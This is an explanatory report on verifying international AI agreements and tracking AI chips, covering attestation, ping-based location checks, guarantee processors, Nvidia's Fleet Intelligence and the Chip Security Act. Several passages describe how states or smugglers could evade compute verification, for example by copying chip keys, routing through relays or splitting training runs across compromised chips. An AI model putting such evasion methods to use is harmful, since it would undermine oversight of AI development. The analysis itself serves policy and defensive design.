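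A determined state could hide a larger site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect forbidden data centres or training runs and gives examples of how to evade them. A state could build underground, pump the heat into a large body of water or put the data centre inside a power plant. It could buy chips through shell companies, make its own or use older ones that attract less attention. Wasil and colleagues would combine methods so that one covers the weaknesses of another. For example, satellites might miss a buried data centre, but customs records or an employee might still reveal it.

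Power readings also produce false alarms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that climate simulations and financial modelling can have power use much like that of AI training, and that no published study has measured how often this would mislead inspectors. It also reports that training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, or about as much as 200 H100s use, so a run that matters to a regulator need not stand out by its power use.

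### Which tools are easiest to set up

Krawec, whose work on the IAEA's information streams came up earlier, assessed 24 of the agency's tools for use in AI governance. The criteria were whether each tool was technically feasible, whether it needed cooperation between countries, whether anyone would be willing to implement it and how soon. Krawec discusses three in detail:

| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility |
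|---|---|---|
| Open-source database | A searchable collection of company announcements, research papers, leaks and hardware shipping data | High |
| Voluntary reporting | Developers publish extra details, such as summaries of compute use and their participation in audits | Medium |
| Physical inventory list | Data centres confidentially list their chips, processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment | Low |

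The ratings mostly reflect how much permission each tool requires. Independent researchers could start the database without asking any government or company. Voluntary reporting depends on developers' goodwill, although the threat of legislation might encourage them to report. Krawec thinks the inventory is a sound idea but rates it low because nobody has the authority to demand it.

If the ratings measured the quality of the evidence, their order would be nearly reversed. News reports and shipping data can suggest that a company has more chips than it admits, but they can't show that 200 chips have left a particular building. An inventory that inspectors can sample could show this. The database still seems worth building first, because it is cheap and would help future inspectors decide where to look.

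### What the draft treaty would do with chips

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that combines nearly all these tools. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to move every group of chips above the 16-H100 limit into declared facilities. It would submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and connections, with serial numbers where available. A technical body would approve each transfer and could send inspectors to watch. Inspectors should be able to reach every site within 12 hours from an international airport.

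Monitoring of new chips would begin in the factory and cover processor and memory production, testing, packaging and assembly. Factories that nobody could monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries would accept continuous monitoring of declared sites through inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and other methods. If these checks could not confirm that the chips were doing only permitted work, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

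The limit of 16 is a compromise. A lower limit would be harder to enforce, and this one would affect few private individuals because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. On the assumptions behind the sampling table, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, so the limit would have to fall at the same rate to give the same protection. It would drop below two chips after two years, or after one year at the tenfold rate that Epoch AI considers most likely. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training methods, and without that ban its chip provisions would not work for long.

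The United States or China could veto a challenge inspection of its own territory, because an Executive Council must approve each one by consensus and those two countries would be its first members. The draft also allows at most 20 inspections per country each year, and both the requesting country and the inspected country must approve the inspectors. The United States and China would also run their own intelligence efforts, which would probably provide much of the reassurance that neither has secret sites.

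### Baker's nuclear case study

The draft relies heavily on arms control precedents, and Baker had already argued from them more systematically in 2023. Baker compared the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, the US-Soviet and US-Russian arms limits, and the bans on nuclear tests. For each type of treaty, the strongest verification system had no known major failures. Weaker predecessors failed, most notably by missing undeclared nuclear facilities, but the countries involved either gave up their weapons programmes or were found out before they had built a weapon.

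This record is encouraging, but the sample is small. Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest systems, and the count would not include any undiscovered violations.

Baker then compares the difficulty of verifying AI chips with that of measures states have already accepted. Data centre locations are sensitive, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Rough calculations suggest that inspecting chips would cost about the same as nuclear safeguards or less, if the rules covered only large-scale training in data centres. Baker expects the main foreseeable difficulties to be manageable if engineers develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' data, and if governments start with a limited system that they can expand. Nuclear inspections grew this way, from research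 reactors to all of a country's nuclear facilities.

The first condition is demanding. It concerns what inspectors do once they reach the chip, which the counting and sealing methods do not determine. Baker also concedes that states are probably less willing to pay for AI verification, because they treat it as a lower priority than nuclear weapons.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" make several distinct objections, and some apply to chips much more than others.

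In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) point out that nuclear materials such as plutonium and highly enriched uranium leave "unique, measurable signatures", so inspectors can find the tiniest traces. They conclude that IAEA-style verification would not work for AI. The heat and power use of large data centres partly answers this objection, since a site with 10,000 chips is hard to hide while it is running. But the site is no longer conspicuous once it is switched off, and swabbing an empty room will not show that it once held chips. The objection therefore still applies to small or dismantled sites.

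In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly commercial uses, whereas the most important geopolitical use of splitting the atom is in weapons. The same chip can run a bank's chatbot or train a forbidden model. Nuclear material has peaceful uses too, but an inspector can measure how enriched uranium is, while a chip looks the same whatever it has been computing. This objection defeats any scheme that only counts chips, but not one that also checks what they compute. Those checks are mostly still prototypes.

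Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI has no input as easy to control as plutonium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have brought many into China despite US export controls, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make equally good ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the supply chain is still very narrow. It depends on TSMC, and only one company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced chips.

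Smuggling under export controls is weak evidence against a register, because those controls have not required anyone to track each chip to its final owner. The prospect of new manufacturers is a better argument against one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China already makes some notable AI chips. A register that China joined could include its factories, but one run by the United States and its allies would cover a smaller share of the world's computing power as Chinese production grew.

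A country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, while Horowitz and Kahn see AI's strategic value as a matter of degree. This makes it hard to choose a "significant quantity" of chips. The IAEA can start from the amount of plutonium in a bomb, but there is no comparable physical basis for choosing 16 H100s. An inspectorate could still use an arbitrary number, as tax authorities do, if governments were willing to keep revising it.

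Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, thinks states will act together only once they agree on what the threat is. A short summary of the article, Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, adds the objections that private companies dominate AI and that AI is intangible and so harder to safeguard than nuclear material.

Private ownership is the weakest of these. Governments already inspect private industry closely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, places two resident inspectors in every commercial nuclear power plant. Under the MIRI draft, companies could keep their chips and data centres. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored building and use them remotely, which is how cloud customers already work. Companies will still worry about trade secrets, as nuclear plant operators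 did.

Chips are easier to control than models because they are physical objects that inspectors can count. Once a developer publishes a trained model, anyone can copy it, and counting chips cannot reverse that. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty could not stop people from using published models, but they would limit how much further anyone could train them.

Stewart's point about agreement is the hardest to answer, and Scher and colleagues don't really dispute it. They write that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept such a treaty. Agreement can also break down later. Wasil warns in Lawfare that any IAEA for AI must take account of the difficulties nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors have faced in Iran, Syria and Russia. A loss of access would in one respect be harder to recover from with chips, because they leave no residue for returning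 inspectors to analyse. Inspectors could count the remaining chips but would have little physical evidence of where the others had gone.

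## How a chip proves its identity, its software and its location

Inspectors can count chips only on the day they visit, but attestation would let a verifier check the same chips over a network at any other time. A chip with suitable hardware can prove which chip it is and what low-level software it started with, and its response time sets an upper limit on its distance from the verifier. All three checks depend on one key staying secret inside a machine that the inspected party owns.

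### One attestation exchange

To check one of the 8,000 chips in the worked example, a verifier relies on a pair of linked keys that the manufacturer gives the chip at the factory. The chip signs messages with its private key, which it never reveals. Anyone can check those signatures with the public key but can't use it to forge them. The manufacturer also installs a certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to that chip. This certificate is usually the last in a chain of certificates that starts with a "root" authority the verifier has decided to trust.

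The verifier has to trust the manufacturer not to have kept a copy of the private key or put the same key in several chips. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), an industry protocol for exchanges like this one, strongly recommends a unique key for each device but leaves the manufacturer to make and install the keys.

Each time the chip powers on, it measures its firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. The measurement is usually a hash, a short string calculated from the entire firmware. Any change to the firmware changes the hash, and with a sound hash function it is impractical to write different firmware with the same hash.

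A program can't be relied on to measure itself, because a tampered version could report the approved hash. Each layer of software therefore measures the next before starting it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) describes a device whose permanent code measures the program that loads the operating system. That program then measures the core of the operating system. Nothing measures the permanent code, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer's description of what it does and trust that nobody can alter it.

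The verifier now sends the chip a fresh random number. Without it, the owner could record a valid reply today and play it back next year, after selling the chip or replacing its firmware. The number has to be unpredictable, and DMTF suggests at least 64 random bits, which allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values.

The chip signs the random number together with its measurements and sends back the result. The verifier has to trust that the private key has never left the chip, because an owner who had copied the key to an ordinary computer could produce a valid signature for any number and any measurements.

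Finally, the verifier checks the certificates and the signature, then compares the measurements with a list of approved values. This list normally comes from whoever wrote the firmware. If they approved a version with a hidden flaw, a chip running it would still pass. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge this when they write of systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'". The verifier should also reject a chip in certain debugging modes, since these can let someone read or change its keys.

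One company could make the chip, write the firmware, supply the approved values and run the verification service. A regulator who accepted the result would then be trusting that company at every step.

A real server also contains a main processor, network cards and usually several AI chips. Birkholz and colleagues treat this as a composite device, in which each part produces its own evidence and the verifier has to assess all of it. In the example, each check of the whole data centre therefore takes at least 8,000 exchanges.

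### The existing standards

Published specifications already cover most of this, although they were written for ordinary computer security. Birkholz and colleagues wrote the RATS architecture for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's protocols. The architecture defines the roles and the kinds of evidence but leaves the message format and chip design open. SPDM defines the messages one component uses to ask another for its certificates, its measurements and a signed reply to a challenge. Many of these messages are optional, so a product can support SPDM without providing signed measurements.

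The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* specifies the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that holds a computer's keys and measurements. The TPM receives these measurements from another component, so a genuine TPM can sign false values if that component is compromised.

CHIPS Alliance's presentation *Caliptra* (2025) describes an open design for a root of trust that manufacturers can build into processors, AI chips and storage drives. Anyone can examine the circuit design and firmware, which helps in finding mistakes, but an outsider would still need evidence that a given chip matches the published design.

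*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018) sets out NIST's advice on protecting firmware from unauthorised changes, detecting any that occur and recovering from them.

| Document | Author or publisher | Version | Formal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATS architecture | Birkholz and colleagues | RFC 9334, January 2023 | Has IETF consensus, but is informational and not on its standards track |
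| SPDM | DMTF | 1.4.0, May 2025 | ISO/IEC 25706:2026 contains the older version 1.3.1 |
| TPM 2.0 Library | Trusted Computing Group | 185, March 2026 | ISO/IEC 11889:2015 is under revision |
| Caliptra | CHIPS Alliance | 2.1, October 2025 | Open-source design |
| SP 800-193 | Regenscheid | May 2018 | Voluntary NIST guidelines |

The ISO/IEC versions lag behind the industry ones. The *TPM 2.0 Library* gained signatures designed to withstand quantum computers, including for attestation keys, only in March 2026, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026), and the ISO/IEC edition is eleven years old. A third edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Trusted platform module library — Part 1* is being prepared, and a twelve-week ballot on the draft of *Part 2* opened on 22 September 2026. Products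 can lag too. The network devices covered by a December 2025 document from Nvidia (2025) use SPDM 1.1.

Conforming to a standard is also weak evidence of resistance to attack. ISO/IEC leave the required level of security out of the TPM standard so that manufacturers can adapt it to different products. A treaty would therefore have to specify separately how much tampering a chip must withstand.

None of these documents defines a figure for training compute. SPDM does let manufacturers and standards bodies define their own messages, so a chip could in principle use it to send a signed count of operations. DMTF had already written SPDM when the joint ISO/IEC committee adopted it, as *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026), through a procedure for existing specifications. An industry group entitled to use that procedure might get a compute-reporting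 format adopted sooner than a committee starting from a draft.

### Location from the time a reply takes

A verifier can also time the exchange. O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe a scheme in which "landmark" servers at known places send the challenges. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km/s and have to go out and back, so:

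Maximum distance = reply time × 200,000 km/s ÷ 2

If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 0.01 × 200,000 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km of the server.

A chip can be much closer to the server than its reply time suggests. Cables rarely run in a straight line, network equipment holds messages in queues, and the chip needs time to sign. The owner can also delay the reply on purpose. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance. No signal can get through the fibre faster than light travels in glass, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away. The random number also has to be unpredictable, because otherwise the owner could have the chip send its signature early and seem closer.

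For export controls, this means that officials need a quick reply to a server outside the forbidden country. A slow reply to a server inside it does not show that the chip is elsewhere. If the outside server is 800 km from the border, a reply in under 8 milliseconds rules the country out. If the reply takes 9 milliseconds, the chip could be in the country, or it could be in the same city as the server but on a slow network. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume in such cases that the chip is in the country. Because network delays can only lengthen the reply time, the verifier can repeat the measurement and keep the shortest result.

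Several servers can narrow the area. Suppose two servers are 1,500 km apart and each gets a reply from the chip in 10 milliseconds. The chip must be within 1,000 km of both, which leaves a lens-shaped area 500 km wide and about 1,320 km long. That is roughly a seventh of the area that one server would leave. A third server, off the line between the other two, could shrink the area further.

Many published methods estimate the actual distance from typical internet delays, which gives a smaller area but is easier to fool. Suppose signals in some region usually take twice as long as they would in a straight fibre. A verifier who allowed for this would read a 10-millisecond round trip as 500 km, but an owner with a direct private cable could be 1,000 km away. Radio is a problem even for the cautious method, because radio signals travel at nearly 300,000 km/s. To cover radio as well as fibre,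 the limit for the same round trip would have to be 1,500 km.

Attackers could also flood the servers with traffic or interfere with their clocks. O'Gara and colleagues propose using many well-protected servers, and some of the methods they review still work when some servers are compromised. For data centres near a border, they suggest adding satellite signals. Ordinary GPS is easy to fake, but some newer services authenticate their signals. The data centre's owner would have to install antennas, and the chip might need a secure clock nearby. Data centres that keep their chips off the internet for security would have to change their networks to use the online method.

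In NIST's 2015 proof of concept for trusted geolocation in cloud computing, an administrator recorded a server's location in the server's security hardware, and attestation then reported that label. This can show that nobody has changed the label, which is useful to a company managing its own servers. But it doesn't measure where the server is, so it can't detect an owner moving the server without changing the label.

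Timing measures the distance to whichever device holds the key. If an owner copied the key into another device and left it in the approved building, the original chip could be anywhere. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider protecting this key the main security issue for location checks. They mention that a secondary processor beside an existing chip could report the location. Something would then also have to stop the owner from separating the two.

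### What a valid reply leaves unproved

The exchange described above doesn't record how much work the chip has done. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding meters to the chip and having it sign their readings. The meters could count clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's calculations, which are fairly easy to track and hard to falsify. But a cycle count, like GPU-hours, reflects how long a chip ran more than how many FLOP it performed. At full speed, the 8,000 chips in the example could perform 2.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 33 days. At the typical utilisation of 20% to 60%, the same number of cycles would correspond to between 4.5 × 10²⁴ and 1.35 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range that includes the EU's threshold.

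A meter on the arithmetic units would come closer to the true figure, but it would also count the repeated forward passes that the European Commission lets developers leave out. It wouldn't record which model the work was for, so someone would still have to match the readings to a declared training run.

Approved firmware doesn't show whether a chip is training a model or serving customers, because the chip can use the same firmware for both. Birkholz and colleagues note that the operating system could measure an application the same way the lower layers are measured. A verifier could then learn which program was running. But the same training program can produce a small model or a very large one, depending on its settings and data. Developers also change their code often, and someone would have to approve each new version. Checks on the work itself mostly use other methods.

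A chip that never reports leaves no evidence. Suppose the 8,000 chips all send accurate readings that add up to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while another 2,000 in the same run send nothing. If they all work at the same rate, the true total is 1.125 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the EU's threshold. Signed readings therefore give only a minimum for the total, and the verifier needs a chip register to know how many chips should report. Even with a register, the verifier can't tell from missing readings whether a chip is broken, disconnected or in another country.

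Each reply is also evidence only about the time of the check. A chip that passes at noon could be running different software by the evening, or be on its way to another site. More frequent checks shorten these gaps, but they make any network fault more disruptive for honest owners.

### A processor that applies the rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposal to fill some of these gaps by adding a secured processor to each AI chip. This "guarantee processor" could monitor and restrict what the chip does. A protective enclosure would surround both and might destroy the chip if it detected tampering. *Part III* of a series on the design (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes the processor as making verifiable claims about the chip's past and future behaviour. Ordinary attestation can't support a claim about the future, because the owner can change the software after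 the check.

The processor could, for example, save samples of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. The comparison could take place inside the enclosure, so the verifier might learn only whether the work matched, without seeing the model or its data.

Another possible rule would limit how many chips can work together. Large training runs need fast connections between chips, so each chip could check its neighbours' identities and block data exchange beyond the limit. O'Gara and colleagues describe how a developer could evade this by dividing a run between clusters that each obey the limit and using a few compromised chips to carry the combined results between them. The developer would then need to tamper with only a handful of chips instead of thousands. Better methods for training over slow connections would make evasion even easier.

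A regulator could also enforce rules through signed digital licences. Each licence would allow a chip to do a certain amount of work, and the chip would slow down or stop after using up that amount. The licence would name one chip and have a serial number, so that the owner could not copy it to other chips or use it twice. Chips that stopped reporting would eventually stop working, which would put pressure on their owners. Licensing would also give the issuer the power to shut down another country's data centres, which is a strong reason for a government to refuse the scheme.

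### How soon it could work

Feasibility estimates vary with the assumed opponent. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that one version of flexHEG could probably be designed and tested in under two years, then retrofitted to existing chips, but that the vast majority of the verification methods they examined would need years of research. Aarne and Petrie thought in April 2025 that a basic system could expand relatively quickly and that a very high level of assurance was likely "given sufficient time", but they did not say how many years that would take. They expect the first versions to be improvised and unsuitable for long-term use between rival states.

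Commercial security is a doubtful basis for the stronger version. Aarne and Petrie note that chip companies rush products to market, test them against less determined attackers and sell them to buyers who can't easily judge their security. Security hardware in most commercial uses protects the owner from somebody else, but here the owner may be the attacker, with unlimited time alone with the chip and possibly the resources of a state. Published physical attacks have already defeated the protections of several commercial secure-hardware products.

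An open design such as Caliptra would allow more scrutiny. But AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia sit on the committee that decides its major technical questions, and the Chinese government might not accept a design controlled by four American companies. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival countries could review an existing design together or develop a new one. Or each side could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the two processors. Putting one side's enclosure inside the other's might make this possible.

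Duplicating the parts would cost more. Aarne and Petrie illustrate this with an increase from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. At $34,000 a chip, 10% would come to about $27 million for the 8,000 chips in the example. A large developer could bear that, but false alarms could be more troublesome. If 1% of the enclosures wrongly disabled their chips each year, the operator would lose about seven chips during the 33-day run, and each loss could interrupt training. The enclosures must also let out the chips' heat.

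Someone would have to check the factories as well. Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If an attacker slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of sampling at least one would be:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With ten compromised devices, the chance that sampling misses them all falls to 1%. Ten chips would contribute almost nothing to a large training run, but Aarne and Petrie warn that a single compromised device might be enough to extract a finished model from the protected system. So sampling is a much better defence against secret training than against theft.

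Existing chips would remain a problem even if the design worked. O'Gara and colleagues warn that changes to the chip itself could take several years to reach production, while companies keep making chips without them. Retrofitting avoids part of that delay, but at 10,000 chips a day, refitting the roughly 20 million shipped by late 2025 would take about five and a half years. A programme could start with the biggest data centres, while inspectors keep track of the remaining chips by counting them.

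## Chip location checks under US export controls

The largest deployment of remote chip checks so far is commercial and is meant to locate chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The company presents the software as a way to stop restricted chips from reaching China. Congress may soon require some kind of location check for exported chips from any manufacturer.

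### How many chips reach China

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of the company's newest systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) contrasts the two statements and argues that Nvidia grew rich on a business that never required it to know where its chips ended up.

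Estimates of the scale of chip smuggling into China vary widely. *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner's October 2026 interview with the researcher Jacob Feldgoise, mentions one estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into the country in 2024 and 2025. That is as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100 equivalents. This unit counts a chip faster than the H100 as more than one, so the two figures may be compatible.

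Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and the chips involved give a minimum for the total number smuggled. Any higher estimate depends on a guess about how much smuggling remains undetected. For example, if the known schemes involved 100,000 chips and half of all smuggled chips went undetected, the total would be 200,000. If 90% went undetected, it would be one million.

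The chips are hard to track because Nvidia often doesn't sell them directly to the final user. Feldgoise explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and that a smuggler can obtain it at any of these sales. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and corporate records to trace likely routes, which include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

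Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US officials secretly put tracking devices in shipments they thought likely to be diverted. This can expose a particular smuggling route, but it won't show where a chip is two years after delivery.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia's technical post from May 2026 presents Fleet Intelligence mainly as a way for customers to keep expensive chips running well. The customer installs a small program called an agent on each server. The agent reads the chips' power use, temperature, utilisation and errors, and the state of the connections between them, and sends the readings to Nvidia's cloud service. It can't change the server's settings. The service is free, and Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects.

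The cryptographic part, attestation, works much like the exchange described in the previous section. Daily or whenever the customer asks, Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service checks each chip's signed measurements against approved values and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia makes the chips, supplies the approved values and decides whether each chip passes.

Attestation works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The service also accepts the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but without attestation. Readings from an H100 could show that it is overheating, but they couldn't prove that the chip is genuine. Nvidia has not said how many of the 100,000 chips belong to each generation, so the number with a cryptographically checked identity could be much lower.

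| What the service reports | Where the information comes from | What protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and firmware, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Measurements from the chip | The chip's signature |
| Power, temperature, utilisation and errors | The agent on the customer's server | No signature that Nvidia describes |
| Location | Network data, server settings and signal delay, according to press reports | Depends on details Nvidia has not published |

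### How the software estimates location

The signed measurements identify a chip and its firmware, but not its location. Nvidia's technical post mentions location only to say that customers can view their chips in groups "enrolled in the same physical or cloud location", and it doesn't mention signal delay. Location Business News' *Nvidia Introduces Opt-In Software to Track and Manage AI GPU Fleets* reports that the software estimates location from network data and system settings rather than GPS. EconoTimes reports that it also uses communication delays.

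Server settings, network addresses and response delay differ in how reliably they show a chip's location. The customer enters the server settings and can enter a false location. A network address shows where traffic joins the internet, so the owner of a smuggled server in China could route its messages through a relay in Malaysia and make the server appear to be in Malaysia. Delay is harder to fake because it limits how far the chip can be from the verifier. If the smuggled server were 3,000 km from the relay, a message would need at least 30 milliseconds to travel there and back through fibre. A verifier in Malaysia that required a reply within 5 milliseconds would reject the server.

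Estimating a chip's location from response delays only works if the chip itself signs a fresh reply and a trusted server does the timing. The chip's owner controls the server that runs the software agent, so if the agent did the timing, the owner could run an altered copy that reported false delays. Nvidia appears not to have published how it measures delay or how accurate the resulting location estimate is. Until it does, outsiders have more reason to trust the software's evidence of a new chip's identity than its evidence of the chip's location.

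### Who sees the results

Customers see the results on a dashboard that Nvidia hosts, and can download reports. In its November announcement, Nvidia says the software lets customers verify their products' identity and location "for BIS audits", meaning audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency. The wording suggests that a provider would show its results to BIS during an audit, not that BIS would monitor them continuously.

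The announcement gives no start date. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia has not said which chip generations the requirement covers, what happens to a provider that refuses, or whether BIS will receive data outside audits.

Nvidia had previously described location checks as optional for customers, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. TechRound reported that Nvidia also told customers the information would stay under their control. That promise is sensible for a company monitoring its own equipment, but export enforcement has to account for customers who may be smuggling the chips themselves.

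Suppose a provider buys 8,000 chips, sends 800 of them to China and installs the agent only on the servers holding the other 7,200. Those 7,200 pass their checks every day, and the dashboard shows no gap because the provider never enrolled the 800 in China. To find the missing chips, someone would have to compare the dashboard with a record of how many chips the provider bought, which Nvidia may not have if the chips went through resellers. A site visit could also reveal the shortfall. Nvidia says it will continue to check customers' sites after delivery but doesn't say how many it visits.

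The requirement also covers only neoclouds, so it would not affect universities that buy chips directly, one of the routes Kondi identified. If the estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips is right, they outnumber the chips in Fleet Intelligence by more than four to one.

Honest resellers have a reason to cooperate. Martin quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that supplies Nvidia hardware in Malaysia, as saying the company will adopt the software if that helps its customers get approval for chips. In his written testimony for the Senate hearing, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), Huang said the software was meant to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

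### CSET's comparison of the methods

In *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen examined whether each alternative was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They considered inspections (in person, by post and by video), inventory software, and three ways of locating a chip electronically. These use satellites, the networks a chip connects to, or the time a signal takes to travel between the chip and trusted servers. CSET calls the last method ping-based location verification.

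Only in-person inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The other methods did not meet the security criterion, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability. This counts against the proposal, described earlier, to have owners send randomly chosen chips to inspectors.

If Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software relies mainly on server settings and network data, it resembles the inventory tools and network-based methods that CSET rejected. It might qualify if it makes chips sign fresh replies and times those replies from trusted servers. CSET prefers a centralised ping-based system, with inspectors visiting sites to follow up suspicious results.

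CSET puts the accuracy of ping-based checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News. A signal travels that distance through fibre and back in about 0.32 milliseconds, so even a small delay in network equipment makes the estimate noticeably worse. An error of 32 km would seldom matter for telling Malaysia from China, but it would matter a lot near a border or to an inspector checking whether chips had moved to another building in the same city.

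CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario. CSET also expects ping-based checks to scale better as companies install more chips. It describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial".

An earlier study, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), was more optimistic about the price. It called delay-based checks "relatively cheap" and estimated that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 trusted servers could provide good accuracy worldwide. Investigating chips that fail to respond would add to the expense. If BIS monitored a million chips abroad and 1% stopped responding each month because of ordinary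 faults, it would have to look for smuggled chips among 10,000 false alarms a month.

CSET wants a single organisation to know where each chip is supposed to be and to report when it isn't there, even after several resales. That organisation could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. In the example with 800 missing chips, it would have a record of all 8,000 and would notice that 800 never replied. CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the timing servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia would have one because it earns money from the customers it would be reporting. At the Senate hearing, Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, but Nvidia could still have sold to smugglers without realising it.

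CSET concludes that location checks would help enforcement by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive, but it does not expect them to prevent smuggling. It thinks policymakers have paid too little attention to the checks' weaknesses.

### Chips that stay put while the user is elsewhere

A location check doesn't identify who is using the chip. An essay in Tech Policy Press gives the example of a chip in Singapore. An American firm might be using it for ordinary cloud services, or a middleman linked to China might be using it to train models. The essay argues that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale and would reveal little about national security without information about who controls the chips and how they are used. The claim about feasibility looks too strong given CSET's findings, but the claim about missing information is correct. A Chinese company that can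 rent chips abroad also has less need to smuggle them.

In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued rules intended to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on American technology. Martin says the rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The rules took effect on 19 November, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA to introduce Fleet Intelligence in 2025 to verify the location* (2026). Nvidia says it is applying them worldwide and would like Congress to give them a clear basis in statute.

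Rudometkin worries that the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region", since customers in Malaysia who have already passed background checks now face more compliance requirements. Fleet Intelligence could help such a customer show that its chips have not moved, but it would help much less in showing who rents them, because readings of power and utilisation don't identify the tenant.

### The Chip Security Act

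Nvidia set the rules for Fleet Intelligence itself and can change them. The Chip Security Act would legally require location checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and it has bipartisan support. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the original version as requiring "chip security mechanisms" in advanced AI chips before export. These could include export certificates, periodic contact with a server to verify location, or software that authenticates the chip. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

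The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's definition of a security mechanism, which can be software, firmware, hardware or something physical. Periodic audits at the buyer's approved site and ping-based checks would both count. One accepted mechanism is enough, and the Commerce Department decides which. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists "company attestations" as another option, apparently meaning statements by companies rather than signed evidence from chips. If Commerce accepted attestations alone, the law would add little to the declarations that smugglers already falsify.

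Commerce would have up to a year after the law's enactment to impose the requirement, longer than in the original bill. The requirement would apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that were feasible when the law passed. It would cover chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so a chip already installed abroad would apparently not be covered until someone re-exported or transferred it.

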